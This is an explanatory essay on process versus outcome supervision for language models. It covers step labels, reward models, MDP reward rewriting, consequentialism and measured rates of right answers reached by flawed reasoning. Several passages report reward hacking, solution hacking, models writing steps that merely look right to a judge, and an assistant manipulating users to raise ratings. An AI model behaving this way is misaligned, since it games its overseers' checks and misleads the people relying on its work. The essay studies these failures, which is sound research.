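# Why the line between process and outcome depends on how the task is described

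## What do process supervision and outcome supervision mean?

Process supervision and outcome supervision are two ways of giving feedback to an AI system during training. Outcome supervision gives feedback only on the final result, while process supervision gives feedback on each step, based on a judgment of the step itself. For example, a teacher who marks only the final answer to a math problem supervises the outcome, while a teacher who marks each line of the working supervises the process.

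The difference between process and outcome is easy to see in sums, because the answer is separate from the working. It is harder to see when a pupil has to hand in a proof, since a proof consists of working, and computer programs raise a similar problem. Most of the terms for discussing this come from research on language models that solve mathematics problems.

### How training by reward works

A language model (or "model") is a neural network that writes text one small piece at a time, with each piece depending on everything before it. Given a word problem, it usually writes out some working before the answer. Each chunk of the working is a step, and the whole sequence, including the last step, which contains the answer, is the trace. The division into steps depends largely on layout. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues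 at DeepMind split traces at line breaks. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI trained their model to put each step on its own line so that software could tell the steps apart.

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times, and a checker, the person or program that accepts or rejects attempts, gives each one a score called the reward. The training program then adjusts the network's internal numbers to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The checker does not have to read the model's working. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a large-scale example from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. For mathematics problems, the model had to put its final answer in a box, and a fixed rule checked the contents. For programming problems, the checker ran the model's code against a prepared set of test cases. The only other reward,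 which had equal weight, was for keeping to the required format.

Software can check work, as answer keys and people do. A proof assistant is a program that checks proofs written in a formal language, a notation strict enough for a computer to process. Lean, one of the best known, accepts a proof only when every inference and every step of a calculation traces back through definitions and earlier theorems to basic axioms and rules. A unit test runs one small part of a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the one the programmer expected. A program can pass a whole collection of these tests, called a test suite, and still go wrong on an input the tests don't cover.

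When no answer key or program can judge the output, researchers often train a second model, called a reward model, to predict the verdicts that a person or an answer key would give. They can use it to pick the best of many attempts or to supply the reward during training. Lightman and colleagues used theirs only for picking, and did no reinforcement learning on the model that wrote the solutions. They use "process supervision" to mean the feedback that trained the reward model. DeepSeek did not use reward models for its reasoning tasks because it found them prone to reward hacking, in which a model learns to score well by exploiting flaws in whatever does the scoring.

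### Two definitions from 2022

Two groups set out the distinction in 2022, in slightly different ways. *Supervise process, not outcomes*, which Stuhlmüller and Byun wrote for Ought, an organisation that was building the AI research assistant Elicit, describes a spectrum. At one end, people build systems out of steps a human can understand and supervise those steps directly. At the other end, engineers optimise systems end to end, tuning all the parts together for whatever improves the final result, and supervise only that result. Their example of the outcome end is MuZero, a program that reached expert level at Go, chess and shogi. One of MuZero's three networks looks like a model of how the game unfolds, but training tuned all three jointly for reward, so nothing guarantees that this network represents the game in a way a person could interpret.

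Stuhlmüller and Byun expect most real systems to fall somewhere between process and outcome supervision. For example, the builders of a system that answers questions from the web could train one network to turn a question into searches, another to pull extracts from the results and a third to summarise them, giving each its own human demonstrations or feedback. That would be process-based. If they instead let the search network learn whatever queries lead to highly rated answers, the system would have the same visible parts but would be somewhat more outcome-based.

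Ought used the distinction to argue for building systems supervised on process, for two reasons. The first was that some tasks offer no outcome to learn from, or none within a useful time. Stuhlmüller and Byun's examples include long-range forecasting, policy decisions and theoretical research. People can still trust such work. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying it, although they had no record of similar telescopes to go by. The second reason was safety. A sufficiently capable system trained on a measure of results will eventually find ways to score well that have little to do with what people wanted, and they thought this could end in catastrophe. If nobody rewards results, there is no measure of results to game. Judging steps may not prevent gaming, though. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026)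 describes process rewards as harder to collect than outcome rewards and easier to hack when their designers specify them badly.

Uesato and colleagues defined the two terms for an experiment comparing both kinds of feedback on grade-school word problems. In their definition, outcome-based approaches supervise the final result, and process-based approaches supervise each step of the reasoning, "including the last step outputting the final result". Steps and results are at opposite ends of Ought's spectrum, but here the result is itself the last step, so process supervision also covers the final answer. They also note that any sequence of actions, not only reasoning, can be supervised either by its result or action by action. In their word problems, the only action is writing a line of reasoning.

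They worried about right answers reached through bad reasoning. Anyone can easily filter out wrong answers by comparing them with a key, but these get through, and a student who reads one may come away more confused than before. They also suggest that, in the longer run, reasoning that people can follow may help them notice when a system is reaching attractive results by deceptive or unethical means.

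Other writers use the terms in still other ways. *Thoughts on process-based supervision*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that Ought's version of process-based supervision has different ingredients from that of Holden Karnofsky, who writes about AI risk.

### Labels

An outcome label is a single judgment of everything the solver submits, while a step label is a judgment of one step. Step labels can have more than two values. Lightman and colleagues asked people to mark each step as positive, negative or neutral, and under their instructions a positive step had to be correct and make progress toward the solution. A step that only swapped the two sides of an equation would presumably have been marked neutral.

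A first-error label marks the earliest wrong step in a solution, or shows that there is none. It takes less work than judging every step, and both groups relied on it heavily. Uesato and colleagues showed annotators the problem, a reference solution and the model's solution, and asked for the first step with a major mistake. They counted a step as a major mistake if it stated something incorrect, or if the solver would have to undo it before reaching the right solution. They then labelled all earlier steps "correct" and that step and all later ones "incorrect", which produced 9,856 step labels from 1,560 annotated solutions. In most of their work for Lightman and colleagues, annotators stopped at the first negative step.

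Labeling every step doesn't guarantee process supervision, though. Uesato and colleagues trained one reward model to predict, after every step, whether the final answer would match the reference, so every step in a solution got the same label. They rightly call this outcome supervision, because nobody had checked the steps.

### One fraction, solved twice

The following problem appears in a screenshot of the labelling tool that Lightman and colleagues used. The denominator of a fraction is 7 less than 3 times the numerator, and the fraction is equivalent to 2/5. What is the numerator? The answer is 14, because 3 × 14 − 7 = 35, and 14/35 is 2/5.

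The model's solution in the screenshot goes as far as 5x = 6x − 14. The two endings below are invented for illustration.

| Line | Correct trace | Trace with two sign errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Numerator x, denominator 3x − 7 | Numerator x, denominator 3x − 7 |
| 2 | x/(3x − 7) = 2/5 | x/(3x − 7) = 2/5 |
| 3 | 5x = 2(3x − 7) | 5x = 2(3x − 7) |
| 4 | 5x = 6x − 14 | 5x = 6x − 14 |
| 5 | 5x − 6x = −14 | 5x − 6x = 14 |
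| 6 | −x = −14 | −x = 14 |
| 7 | x = 14 | x = 14 |

In the right-hand column, the solver subtracts 6x from both sides at line 5 and loses the minus sign on the 14. Line 6 follows from line 5. At line 7 the solver loses another sign, writing x = 14 when −x = 14 gives x = −14, and the two errors cancel. If the solver had made only the first error, the answer would have been −14, and checking it against an answer key would have revealed the mistake.

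Whether the right-hand trace is acceptable depends on the task description, which states what the solver must hand in and what makes it acceptable. The artifact is what the solver hands in for checking. If the task is "give the number", the artifact is the number 14, lines 1 to 6 are scratch work, and both traces pass.

Now suppose the task is "prove that the number is 14". The artifact is the whole argument. Reaching 14 gets no credit, because it is given in the question, so the checker has to decide whether each line follows. The left-hand trace passes, since the problem assumes that such a fraction exists and deriving x = 14 from the conditions is therefore enough. The right-hand trace fails, and its first error is at line 5, 5x − 6x = 14.

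The first-error label is the least disputable one in the right-hand trace, because three different ways of checking the lines all place the first error at line 5. Under the rule of Uesato and colleagues, lines 5, 6 and 7 are all incorrect because they come at or after the mistake. A checker who asked only whether each line follows from the one above would reject lines 5 and 7 but pass line 6. A checker who asked only whether each line is true of the fraction in the problem would reject lines 5 and 6 but accept line 7, since the numerator really is 14.

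Leading models have produced solutions of the type in the right-hand column, which reach a correct answer despite a fatal defect in the reasoning. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) tested models on 32 questions, chosen because every correct answer from a baseline model had relied on faulty reasoning. It reports right answers with wrong steps at a rate of 4 in 29 for GPT-5-thinking and 12 in 25 for o4-mini. Questions selected this way will overstate how often this happens in general. For a broader count, *Reasoning Jury* (2026) used a panel of models to search for defects in the traces that nemotron-3-super wrote for AIME 2026, an American competition with integer answers. Traces with the right answer averaged 0.99 defects, 0.17 of them fatal, while traces with the wrong answer averaged 4.86, 2.31 of them fatal. Because the judges were themselves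 models, the exact figures deserve some caution.

Researchers disagree about which of the two gradings counts as judging the outcome. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, an outcome reward evaluates the final answer, so it must accept both traces. In the survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), an outcome reward model evaluates the whole response, including the working, and its single score may represent final-answer correctness or some other measure of quality. Such a model could reject the right-hand trace and still be an outcome reward model. *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025) defines a process reward model as a function that divides a trace into pieces and assigns a number to each, which makes an outcome reward model the trivial case of a process reward model.

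The right-hand trace was the same in both gradings, and only the instruction above it changed. That suggests that "outcome" means whatever the task description asks for, and that anyone could turn process supervision into outcome supervision by rewording the question. But 5x − 6x = 14 is a mistake however the question is phrased, and a person who reads line 5 learns something that a person who reads only line 7 does not. This leaves open whether the difference between process and outcome lies in the work or in the wording.

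## Can every judgement of the steps be rewritten as a judgement of the outcome?

Rewording the fraction problem changed what a checker who reads line 5 is judging, from the working to the artifact. The same rewording works for nearly any feedback on steps. A trace can be written as a sequence of lines s₁, s₂, …, sₙ, and a judgement can be treated as a rule that takes a trace and returns a verdict.

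If the task description counts only sₙ as the outcome, a judgement is outcome feedback when its verdict depends only on sₙ, so that two traces with the same last line always get the same verdict. An answer key meets this condition. The checker who reads line 5 is giving process feedback, because she accepts only one of the two fraction traces even though both end in x = 14.

Now suppose the description counts the whole trace as the outcome, and the test still requires that traces with the same outcome get the same verdict. Two traces with the same outcome are now the same trace, so the checker passes, even though she reads and decides exactly what she did before. Every other consistent rule for judging traces also passes, even an arbitrary one that rejects any trace with more than six lines, so this description leaves no process feedback.

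Judgements of the outcome can also be rewritten as judgements of the steps. Uesato and colleagues counted the last line as a step, so checking it against an answer key gives feedback on one step. Likewise, a judgement of the whole trace is a judgement of its last line given everything above it. If rewriting steps as outcomes shows that all supervision is outcome supervision, then by the same reasoning all supervision is also process supervision.

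### Moving the history into the state

Designers of reinforcement learning systems use a version of this argument as a practical tool. Researchers usually describe the learner's situation as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and rewards that depend only on the present state and action. Such rewards are called Markovian, and the standard equations for calculating the best policy, meaning the best rule for choosing actions, require them.

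If the state is the line the solver has just written, both fraction traces end in the same state, x = 14. A reward of 1 for reaching 14 by valid steps, and 0 otherwise, is then not Markovian, because it would have to give that state two different values. Adding a flag to the state makes the reward Markovian. The flag starts at 0, switches to 1 when the solver writes a line that doesn't follow from the one above, and never switches back.

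| Line | Correct trace | Flag | Trace with two sign errors | Flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5x = 6x − 14 | 0 | 5x = 6x − 14 | 0 |
| 5 | 5x − 6x = −14 | 0 | 5x − 6x = 14 | 1 |
| 6 | −x = −14 | 0 | −x = 14 | 1 |
| 7 | x = 14 | 0 | x = 14 | 1 |

The traces now end in different states, so the reward can depend on the final state alone. It is 1 if x = 14 and the flag is 0, and 0 otherwise.

*Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards* (2011) gives another example that needs only one bit. To reward a learner only the first time it reaches a goal, the designer adds a bit to the state that records whether the learner has been there before. The general construction goes back to Bacchus and colleagues in 1996. It pairs each possible sequence of states in the original problem with exactly one sequence of enlarged states. A policy for the enlarged problem keeps its value when translated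 back, so solving the enlarged problem also solves the original.

When a reward depends on more complicated facts about the history, a designer can attach a small machine that reads the history as it unfolds and enters a final state when the reward's condition holds. *Specifying Non-Markovian Rewards in MDPs Using LDL on Finite Traces (Preliminary Version)* (2017) attaches one machine per condition and calls the resulting larger problem the standard solution.

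A designer who can't find a compact flag can put the entire history into the state, but the number of states then grows exponentially with the length of the history. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) gives this number as on the order of (|S| + |A|)^H, for |S| states, |A| actions and a history of H steps. If the states and actions total ten, a history of seven steps gives ten million. For the rewards the paper studies, which combine objectives that discount the future differently, adding one number per objective to the state is enough.

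Rewards given along the way can also be moved to the end. The state includes a running total of the rewards, and the learner receives the whole sum at the last step. Every trace then has the same total reward as before, as long as later rewards count as much as earlier ones.

The rewritten version still requires judging the steps. Switching the flag correctly at line 5 takes the same knowledge of algebra as marking line 5 wrong. The reward depends only on the final state because the steps are now checked while the state is being updated.

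### The same move in ethics

Moral philosophers have argued about a similar rewriting for decades. Consequentialists hold that an act is right if no available alternative has a better outcome. Their opponents reply that an act might have the best consequences and still be wrong, as when a judge convicts an innocent man to avert a riot. "Consequentializing" an opposing theory answers such cases by counting the act itself as part of the outcome. Brown's *Consequentialize This* (2011) quotes James Dreier's 1993 recipe, which takes the features of an act that the theory treats as relevant and builds them into the consequences. If a theory forbids breaking promises, a broken promise becomes a bad consequence. If the ban is absolute, avoiding that consequence takes priority over every other consideration.

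This rewriting requires a broad notion of an outcome. Utilitarians tend to count only what an act causes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing*, it is now standard to count everything that would be the case if someone performed the act, including the act itself. Expanding the outcome from sₙ to the whole trace broadens it in the same way.

Douglas Portmore argued in *Consequentializing moral theories* (2007) that any plausible non-consequentialist theory can be restated as a consequentialist one. A mechanical method called the Footian Procedure does this by ranking the outcome of every act the original theory permits above the outcome of every alternative it forbids. The restated theory then permits and forbids the same acts. Dreier concluded that the two theories are only notational variants, like giving the boiling point of water as 100 degrees Celsius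 or 212 degrees Fahrenheit. Anyone wholly convinced that judgements of steps can be rewritten as judgements of outcomes would have to conclude that process and outcome supervision are also notational variants.

Adding penalties for bad acts doesn't always turn a judgement of the steps into a judgement of the outcome. Suppose Abe can stop Bert and Carl from breaking their promises only by breaking one of his own. Many people think he shouldn't, yet one broken promise seems a better outcome than two. Consequentializers usually respond by letting the ranking of outcomes depend on who is choosing, so that Abe ranks highest the world in which he keeps his promise, but a bystander needn't. In *Consequentializing and Its Consequences*, S. Andrew Schroeder describes the version for an absolute rule against lying, in which each person treats her own lies as infinitely bad.

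Brown thinks this concedes too much. He treats a moral theory as a rule that picks out the permitted options in each situation, where the options are whole possible worlds. The theory is consequentialist only if exactly one ranking of worlds generates all its picks. He proves that this happens when, and only when, the theory meets three conditions:

- It permits the same options to anyone who faces the same choice.
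- It always permits at least one option.
- If it permits x and forbids y when both are available, it never permits y in any other situation where x is available.

Abe's constraint violates the condition that everyone has the same permissions. Brown rejects the repair that makes the ranking depend on the chooser. How Abe's worlds compare with Bert's never affects what either should choose, so many such rankings would fit the theory equally well, and there would be no single good that everyone ought to maximise. A theory that absolutely forbids violating rights may leave a person with no permitted option if everything she could do violates somebody's rights.

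His example for the remaining condition is a theory that permits any option with at least 80% of the well-being of the best one. If the options have well-being of 80, 100 and 120, the threshold is 96, so the theory forbids the 80 and permits the 100. If a 60 takes the place of the 120, the threshold falls to 80 and the theory permits both the 80 and the 100. No fixed ranking can match both results, because it would have to put the 80 below the 100 in the first case and level with it in the second.

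These limits don't apply to most feedback on steps. If a checker's verdict on each trace depends only on that trace, the verdicts rank the traces. Grading on a curve doesn't give such a ranking, because each verdict also depends on the other solutions. A teacher who accepts any solution that scores at least 80% of the best in the batch can fail a solution in one batch and pass an identical one in another. A judgement of the trace alone also can't take into account that a pupil copied it from a neighbour, since the copy and the original are the same trace. These judgements can be rewritten as judgements of the outcome only if the outcome includes the rest of the batch or the circumstances in which the solution was written.

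Other critics doubt that matching verdicts settle the question. W. D. Ross and E. F. Carritt thought that promise-breaking is bad only because it is wrong. On their view, a theory that derives the wrongness from the badness has the explanation backwards. The same objection can be made about the two-error trace, which is bad because line 5 doesn't follow from line 4. A checker needs to know that before she can reject the whole trace.

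*The Consequentializing Argument Against...Consequentializing?* presents a dilemma. Either the restated theory leaves out features that matter to the original, so their verdicts differ, or it includes them and is no longer a substantive form of consequentialism. Supervision faces much the same dilemma. If the outcome is only the last line, the two-error trace passes when it should fail. If the outcome is the whole trace, the verdict is right, but "outcome supervision" no longer rules anything out.

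### Utility over whole histories

The same problem arose in a debate about how advanced AI systems would behave. A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, and an agent maximises expected utility if it always chooses the option with the highest average utility, weighted by probability. Coherence arguments are meant to show that an agent who doesn't do this will end up worse off. For example, a trader might prefer apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples, each strongly enough to pay a penny for the swap. She could then trade her apple for a cherry, the cherry for a banana and the banana for an apple, and have an apple again but be three cents poorer.

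In 2018 the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah argued that any behaviour maximises some utility function over histories. He used this to dispute some people's inference that a very capable AI would pursue goals in the world because it would have no inconsistencies left for others to exploit. For any policy, the function can give 1 point for each moment at which the agent does what that policy would do, given everything that has happened so far, and 0 for each moment at which it does something else. Over 100 moments the policy scores 100, and anything that departs from it scores less. If some runs can end early, an agent might gain by departing once to keep the run going, but a function that awards nothing after the first departure prevents that.

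A robot that only twitches left and right therefore maximises a utility function, and so does the fruit trader, if her utility depends on the trades she makes and not on what she ends up holding. So knowing that a system maximises utility over histories doesn't help predict what it will do. The claim does rule out some behaviour when utility depends only on the final state of the world. If the trader prefers more money to less, no utility function over her final holdings can fit those three trades.

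Shah's construction shows that the argument for goals in advanced AI systems needs another premise, not that such systems will lack goals. That premise may come from how systems are trained. If developers reward a system for the state of things at the end of each task, going round in circles will get little reward and training will tend to remove it. Katja Grace's reply to Shah, *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021), takes goal-directed behaviour to mean consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely, and argues that coherence arguments do create pressure towards it. Her claim can be true even though the twitching robot is possible, because pressure towards goal-directed behaviour doesn't guarantee it.

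### What a new description leaves unchanged

Rewriting a judgement of the steps as a judgement of the outcome preserves the ranking of traces, so a learner with unlimited attempts could arrive at the same policy under either description. Real training is limited, however, and feedback provides more than a ranking.

Feedback on line 5 identifies the place that needs to change. If a model writes the two-error trace and receives only a single "fail" for the whole trace, the simplest learning rules make all seven lines less likely, including the four sound ones. This evens out because the sound lines also appear in traces that pass, but only over many attempts. A first-error label leaves lines 1 to 4 alone from the start. How useful the label is depends on how much of its information the single verdict already contains. Calling the full list of verdicts a judgement of the outcome would lose no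 information, but the list would still consist of step labels.

A checker can mark line 5 as soon as the solver writes it, but can judge the finished trace only after line 7. The delay hardly matters for seven lines of algebra. But the events that settle a long-range forecast, one of Ought's examples, may be years away. Calling the written reasoning "the outcome" doesn't make those events happen sooner or affect whether someone catches a mistake before anybody acts on it.

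Redescribing the task also doesn't make the steps easier to check or change who can check them. A short program can compare line 7 with an answer key a million times with very little computing, which is roughly how DeepSeek graded mathematics. The same program can't find the lost minus sign in line 5, which takes a reader who knows algebra or a program that can check it. If a school changes its instructions from "give the number" to "prove that the number is 14", its teachers have more marking to do, whether or not anyone still calls the lines above the answer "process".

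This is why the distinction can be useful even though people can redescribe it. Left and right depend on which way someone is facing, but people can still use them to give directions once everyone knows which way that is. Similarly, once a developer has said that the outcome is the boxed number, a colleague can tell from the terms "outcome supervision" and "process supervision" whether anyone needs to read the working.

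Calling the whole trace an outcome is also useful because it helps show how a model might game the steps. Ought expected process supervision to leave no results to game, but the model produces every step the judge reads, and training on the judge's approval may teach it to write steps that look right to that judge, whether or not they are. Ought's argument still has some force, because a model rewarded only for line 7 can write anything in lines 1 to 6, while a judge who reads every line has a chance to catch mistakes in all of them.

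## What is the outcome when the task asks for an answer?

When a task asks for a number, the outcome seems to be whether that number is right. In a 2022 experiment, training on that outcome and training on the steps led to almost the same share of right answers. In a 2023 experiment, training on the steps did clearly better. The apparent size of the difference in either experiment depends on whether a right answer with wrong working counts as a success.

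### Grade-school word problems

Uesato and colleagues used GSM8K, a set of word problems whose answers are all whole numbers, and a language model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They trained one version on final answers alone. Given five worked examples, the model attempted each training problem 96 times, and a program kept the attempts that ended in the right number, even if the working was wrong. The researchers trained the model to reproduce those attempts and then repeated the procedure.

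They trained another version to imitate the solutions people had written for the dataset. They count this as process supervision because people supply every step, although nobody judges the steps the model writes. Imitation needs much more human writing than training on final answers, because a written solution takes hundreds of tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes) and a final answer takes one to four.

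The researchers measured two kinds of error. The final-answer error rate is the share of test problems that a model gets wrong. The trace error rate is the share of correctly answered problems in which the model's solution has at least one wrong step. Checking answers against a key doesn't reveal these steps, so people read each model's solutions to 200 problems, with two readers per solution.

| Training | Final-answer error | Trace error | Range for trace error |
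|---|---|---|---|
| On final answers | 23.5% | 19.8% | 7.9–31.7% |
| On human solutions | 22.3% | 11.4% | 4.8–18.0% |

The ranges are wide because the readers often disagreed. The low end counts only errors that both readers found, and the high end counts errors that either found. The ranges overlap, but the model trained on final answers did worse at both ends. In one of its solutions, which the researchers picked because it was bad, a man uses six face masks a day. The model then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" and doubled the six to get 12, the correct total.

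If the task is to give the number, the model trained on final answers succeeds on 76.5% of the problems and the one trained on human solutions on 77.7%. If the task is to give the number with sound working, multiplying each model's success rates for the number and the working gives about 61% and 69%. With the same models and solutions, the gap grows from about one point to seven or eight, though it could be anywhere from 3 to 12 depending on which readers' rule is used.

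### What a reward model learns from answers

Uesato and colleagues trained a reward model to predict the final-answer label at every step. Its predictions matched people's judgements of the steps 85% of the time, but matched the final-answer labels only 77% of the time.

Their explanation is that checking the answer would require the reward model to work it out, and spotting a bad step is easier. A reward model that couldn't solve the fraction problem might still detect that −14 had turned into 14. Part of the cause may also be that the final-answer label on line 1 depends on mistakes the solver hasn't made yet, so line 1 gives the reward model little information for predicting it. This can't be the full explanation, because the researchers got similar results when they compared only the last step, where the whole solution is in view.

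Using this reward model to choose among the imitating model's attempts also cut trace error, from 11.4% to 4.4%. Trace error covers only solutions with right answers, so the reward model must have been responding to something besides the answer. Training a model against the reward model's scores, instead of filtering its attempts with the answer key, cut trace error from 12.4% to 5.5%. So "outcome supervision" describes where the labels come from, not necessarily what a reward model learns to detect.

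They warn that this may be particular to mathematics, where a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer, so labels on answers carry a lot of information about steps. In other tasks, a bad step can improve the outcome. An assistant that manipulates its users may get higher satisfaction ratings than an honest one, and training a reward model on those ratings would not teach it to penalize the manipulation.

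### Two things called outcome supervision

Lightman and colleagues used MATH, a set of competition problems much harder than those in GSM8K. For each test problem, a fixed model wrote up to 1,860 solutions, a reward model picked the one it rated highest, and a program compared its final answer with the answer key. The score therefore counted right answers, including those reached by bad working.

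Their largest reward models started from GPT-4. One was trained on about 800,000 human labels of individual steps in 75,000 solutions, and the solutions it picked were right on 78.2% of 500 test problems. The other was trained on final answers and did only slightly better than taking the most common answer. They also tested both on 234 questions from recent exams in calculus, chemistry, physics and contest mathematics, with 100 attempts at each. The step-trained model scored 72.9%, the answer-trained model 63.8% and the most common answer 61.3%.

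This comparison can't isolate the effect of step labels, because the two reward models also learned from different numbers of solutions, chosen in different ways. Human labelling is expensive, so the researchers mostly showed people solutions that ended in a wrong answer but that their current reward model rated highly, since those would teach it the most. Only about 14% of the labelled solutions were correct. The answer-trained model learned from 100 randomly drawn solutions per problem, a set more than ten times as large as the labelled one. The researchers thought that training it only on the labelled solutions would cause problems, since most of them were wrong, and mixing some in with the random ones didn't help.

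To change only the label, the researchers needed far more labels than people could supply, so they used the large step-trained model as the labeller. A smaller model wrote between 1 and 200 solutions per problem, and the researchers trained reward models on these same solutions with three kinds of label. The first passes a solution if its final answer matches the key. The second passes a solution only if the large model accepts every step. Both give a single verdict on the whole solution, and the paper calls both outcome supervision. The third consists of the large model's label for each step, up to the first step it rejects.

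The fraction problem shows how the labels differ, assuming the large model spots every error. The middle column is the trace in which the solver drops one minus sign and ends with −14.

| Label | Correct trace, answer 14 | One sign error, answer −14 | Two sign errors, answer 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final-answer check | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Verdict on the whole solution | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Step labels | No error | Error at line 5 | Error at line 5 |

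Reward models trained on step labels did best at every dataset size. Those trained on whole-solution verdicts came next, and did noticeably better than those trained on the final-answer check. Lightman and colleagues attribute the difference between the two outcome methods to solutions like the one in the right-hand column, which the final-answer check rewards but the large model can reject.

The experiment therefore measured two gains. The first comes from replacing the final-answer check with a verdict on the whole solution, which shows that something is wrong with a solution that ends in 14. The second comes from replacing that verdict with step labels, which show where the mistake is. Both gains count as benefits of process supervision if the outcome is the number, but only the second does if the outcome is the whole solution.

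The paper says it is unclear which baseline is right. Checking the final answer more clearly judges the outcome, but its main weakness is that it accepts solutions that reach the right answer through bad reasoning. The researchers think MATH arguably overstates this problem. They prefer judging the whole solution because it better represents fields where right answers with bad reasoning are rarer, but they invite readers to draw their own conclusions.

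One reason to hesitate over their preference is cost. The large model that judged the whole solution had learned from hundreds of thousands of step labels, and it had to judge each step to produce a single "pass" or "fail", so this is not a cheap way to get outcome supervision. The large model also makes mistakes that an answer key would catch. In one problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag of five differently coloured balls. Alice moves a ball to Bob's bag, Bob then moves one back, and the question is how likely the two bags are to end up with the same contents. One solution counted 5 favourable cases out of 30 instead of 10, so it answered 1/6 instead of 1/3, and the large model missed the error.

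The two papers seem to disagree about whether step labels lead to more right answers. Lightman and colleagues think the amount of labelling explains this. In their small-scale data, a little process supervision performs about as well as a lot of outcome supervision, which fits the earlier result. As the number of labels grows, process supervision does better than outcome supervision.

The two outcome labels disagree only when a model reaches a right answer by wrong reasoning or the large model makes a mistake. The more often models reach right answers by wrong reasoning, the more the choice between the labels matters.

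### How often right answers have wrong reasoning behind them

Several groups have since had experts read the reasoning behind right answers. *Brains vs. Bytes* (Mahdavi, Daliri and colleagues, 2025) used problems shortlisted for the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a competition for school pupils. Its seven evaluators were former national-level Olympiad medallists or had, or were working towards, a relevant doctorate. In *Right Is Not Enough* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), graduate students with competition experience marked solutions by the models DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. The thirteen judges for *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) had taken part in the IMO or reached the last stages of selection for it.

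| Study | Problems | Model | Right answers without sound reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahdavi and colleagues | IMO shortlists | DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.0, o1-mini | 100% |
| | | o1 | 87.5% |
| | | o3-mini | 85.7% |
| Guo and colleagues | IMO | DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B | 100% |
| | Chinese olympiad, preliminary round | | 46.2% |
| | Olympiad problems from an online forum | | 42.3% |
| Dekoninck and colleagues | Final-answer competitions | o3 | Almost 30% |
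| | | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8% |

Some of these figures rest on few solutions. The IMO row for Guo and colleagues covers 13 right answers. Just under half of their 117 right answers overall had sound reasoning. The standards also differ. Mahdavi and colleagues required a solution to be fully correct, so the 100% includes some solutions with useful partial work. Dekoninck and colleagues told their judges how many omissions and small mistakes to allow.

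Judges make mistakes too. Two judges graded about a tenth of the proofs in the Open Proof Corpus and agreed on 90.4%. Two judges agree when both are right or both are wrong, so if each errs independently with probability p, then (1 − p)² + p² = 0.904, and p is about 5%. Most disagreements arose because one judge had overlooked an error, so the true shares of flawed solutions are probably somewhat higher than measured.

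Guo and colleagues attribute the flaws to training on outcomes. But both of their models were trained that way, with no model trained on its steps for comparison, so we can't tell from their results whether training on outcomes caused the bad reasoning or merely failed to remove it.

Ordinary slips can't easily explain rates this high. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 plant an error in each of 95 worked solutions, mostly in science and mathematics, and checked the results by hand. Only four still reached the right answer. Because they had asked for errors that would change the answer, this will understate how often a slip leaves the answer right, but it fits the view that a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer.

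Guesses are different, because a solver can guess the right answer and then write working that fits it. Mahdavi and colleagues give the example of finding every function f for which f(x² − y²) = x f(x) − y f(y). A model tries f(x) = kx, checks that it works and gives it as the solution. The answer is right, but the model hasn't shown that no other function works, which is the hard part of the problem. A checker who reads line by line might find no false line, because the solution is wrong only in what it leaves out.

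A model can most easily reach the right answer for bad reasons when a question has only two possible answers. Recchia and colleagues collected arguments by GPT-4 about whether 648 short programs did what they should. Annotators found problems in 323 of the arguments for the correct verdict. But for about half of the programs, GPT-4 first reached the wrong verdict, and the researchers then prompted it to argue for the right one. The figure therefore measures how well a model defends a verdict it was given, not how often it reaches one for bad reasons.

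### When a valid method counts as the wrong one

In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) tested eleven newer models on mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from competitions and from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions. They looked for what they call solution hacking, in which a model reaches the right answer by guessing, searching or listing cases at the step the problem was supposed to test.

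Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest share of hacked solutions among its right answers, at 8.2%, followed by Kimi K3 at 11.0%. Seven others, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, fell between 17.8% and 23.9%. DeepSeek V3.2 had 28.8%, and GPT-4.1, which the researchers included as a weaker reference model, had 44.1%.

Counting all solutions, including those with wrong answers, Ren and colleagues classed 2.2% of solutions to easy textbook problems as hacked, 28.3% of those to competition problems and 37.4% of those to Humanity's Last Exam. Difficulty isn't the only influence, because PHYBench, a very hard set of physics problems, had a rate of 16%, the lowest of the harder sets. They suggest that its answers, which are formulas, may be harder to guess and check than whole numbers. If so, task writers affect how often models hack a task when they choose the form of the answer.

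A panel of three models produced these rates, and the researchers compared its judgments with experts' labels on a few hundred solutions. The panel missed 39% of the hacks that experts had confirmed and wrongly flagged 17% of the clean solutions. The researchers call their rates lower bounds because the misses outnumbered the false alarms. But experts found hacks in 35% of the solutions in that sample, and when hacks are rarer, false alarms can outnumber misses. If a model hacked 10 solutions in every 100, a panel with the same error rates would catch about 6 of them and wrongly flag about 15 clean solutions, giving a measured rate of 21%. The panel flagged very few solutions to the easy problems, so its false alarms must be less common there, but the lowest rates could still be too high.

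Solution hacking also covers some reasoning that contains no mistake. In one example from Ren and colleagues, a model has to find six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. It takes the sixth root of the number, about 200,162, tests nearby odd numbers for primality, and multiplies runs of six consecutive primes until one gives the right product. They class this as a hack because the model searched when the problem called for a derivation from number theory. But a whole number has only one prime factorisation, so six primes with the right product must be the answer.

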